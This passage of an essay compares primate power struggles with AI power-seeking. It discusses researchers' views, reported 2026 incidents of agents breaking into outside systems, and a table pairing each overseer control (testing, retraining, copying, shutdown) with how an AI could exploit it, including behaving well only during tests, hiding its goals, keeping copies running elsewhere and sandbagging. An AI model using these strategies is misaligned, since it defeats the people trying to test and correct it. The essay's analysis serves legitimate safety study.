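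Turner predicts that it will be easier to steer AI agents towards power than towards other goals, and that they will seek power in unfamiliar settings without a larger plan. The breaches of 2026 give his view mixed support. OpenAI's main model sometimes earned rewards for probing outside systems, which fits steps 4 and 5. But the agents lost interest in Hugging Face once the access proved useless, which is weak evidence against step 6.

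An agent that wants power for its own sake and one that wants it only for the task may act identically while the task lasts. Rewarding results may therefore strengthen either motive. Turner suggests training that also takes account of what happens inside the model, where the two motives might differ.

### Learning about power and about AI at the same time

A young baboon inherits whatever abilities it needs to follow rank and spends years learning the voices and families of one group, but nothing it learns this way teaches it what a baboon is. A language model gets much of its knowledge of politics from human writing, which also explains how companies build and use language models. Ngo and colleagues note that models trained on internet text can describe neural networks at length. When someone asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to print the source code at its own web address, it invented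 code that called a language model much like itself. Its training text apparently included enough about OpenAI for it to guess what it was.

Drexler points out that models also learn from the writing of people who value their own survival and pursue power, and can reproduce these patterns when the context calls for them. He calls this the mimicry channel, and expects such patterns to be easier to change than evolved drives because they depend on context. His expectation fits OpenAI's preliminary finding that its models broke into outside systems far less often with customers' usual software and instructions. But for the same reason, developers may not discover a pattern until a user happens to trigger it.

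A modern language model may never go through a stage like the baboon's, in which it knows a lot about rank but very little about what it is. Primates can show that an agent may compete for power without reflective self-knowledge, but developers are mostly building agents that will have read about both power and self-knowledge. The primate evidence therefore understates the risk. A baboon could not pretend to be harmless during an experiment and then act differently later, because it does not know what an experiment is. A model that has read about safety tests has at least the knowledge it would need to do this, though Ngo and colleagues warn that models do not reliably apply what they know to their own situation.

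Yeroen had lived with his rivals and could judge from experience how each would respond to an offer. An AI newly installed in a company knows about office politics in general, but not who in that office owes whom a favour. In this respect the primate evidence overstates the risk, though only until the AI gets access to the company's email. Unlike Yeroen, the AI could also pass on what it had learned to other copies of itself. Drexler describes fleets of systems that share updates based on their combined experience.

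### Overseers who can test, retrain, copy and stop their rivals

The males at Arnhem had roughly similar abilities, and none could read another's thoughts or change what he wanted. LeCun thinks AI will be much easier to control than people because developers can modify its objective directly, while people can shape one another's aims only indirectly, through education and laws. If developers use this advantage well, the risk from AI is much lower than the primate cases suggest.

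The same facts would be useful to an AI that understood them:

| What overseers can do | How this limits the AI | What the AI could gain by understanding it | Closest case among primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test it | They may catch bad behaviour before release | It could behave well only during tests | A subordinate waits until a dominant is not looking |
| Retrain it | They can change what it wants | It could protect its goals by hiding them | A rival can punish another, but not rewrite his desires |
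| Copy it | They can rerun one decision many times | It could find partners with the same abilities | Close relatives support one another |
| Stop it | They can end its activity at once | It could keep a copy running elsewhere | Ntologi's rivals drove him out, but he returned |

The largest difference from primate politics is that an AI can be copied. The three Arnhem males wanted different things, and their alliances broke down over females or rank. Copies of an AI that all want the same outcome, whichever copy achieves it, would have nothing to divide and little reason to betray one another. But copies that each want a good score for themselves are as much rivals as the chimpanzees were. Some agents on the message board tried to pass their own tasks, while others agreed to ruin their own chances to help the group. A coalition of copies could therefore probably become larger and more stable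 than primate coalitions suggest.

Overseers' control in practice also depends on whether they want to use it. In the 2019 debate, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and he took this as evidence that a company could correct a bad objective. Russell drew the opposite lesson. He argued that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, and that although the company could reset the objective, the pursuit of profit stopped anyone from switching the system off. Overseers can change an AI's objective once they see the harm, but they may see it late and may profit from leaving it alone.

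Overseers can also design allies, whereas a chimpanzee can only enlist existing ones against a rival. LeCun suggested building a second AI solely to neutralise a dangerous one, and expected the second to win on the grounds that specialised machines beat general ones. Such an ally must be trustworthy, though, and METR had to study the Hugging Face attack with help from a model that had taken part in it.

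### Silent animals and fluent models

Animals can seem to know less about themselves than they do, as the gorilla Mopie did before his training. Language models tend to seem to know more than they do, because they are trained on a great deal of text in which people write about AI and about themselves in the first person. A model can say that it is a neural network, or that it does not want to be switched off, without either statement affecting what it does.

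Tests may miss some of what apes know about themselves, and models' self-reports may overstate what models know about themselves. Either error would make primates and models look more different than they are. In the first case, apes are weaker evidence that an agent can seek power without self-knowledge, and anyone relying on them would overestimate the danger from an AI that knows nothing about itself. In the second case, habit may explain more of the models' behaviour than their self-reports suggest, and primates would be a closer match for them.

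Boudry goes further in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that an animal deceives because doing so has helped its genes to spread, whereas a language model already in use gains nothing from a successful lie. He concludes that models only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to love. But training can favour behaviour that fools the people who reward it, as it did with the simulated claw, so a model can learn to mislead people because doing so worked in training.

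Boudry accepts that the appearance of scheming can be worrying enough. It made no difference to the human player whom Cicero betrayed whether the program had a motive. But whether a model has a motive does matter for predicting what it will do next. A model that is imitating a schemer would probably stop when the context no longer suggested that role, while one with a goal of its own would look for another way to reach it.

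Researchers can check a model's words against its behaviour far more thoroughly than anyone could check de Waal's reading of Yeroen, because they can rerun the model from the moment of decision. When Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, what the model wrote about its situation was a poor predictor of what it would do.

A model's failure on a test can also be misleading. The baboons at Tsaobis had no reason to hide an ability to recognise themselves, but a model might hide what it knows about its situation if a high score would lead its developers to restrict it. Overseers should therefore be less reassured by a low score as models get better at recognising tests.
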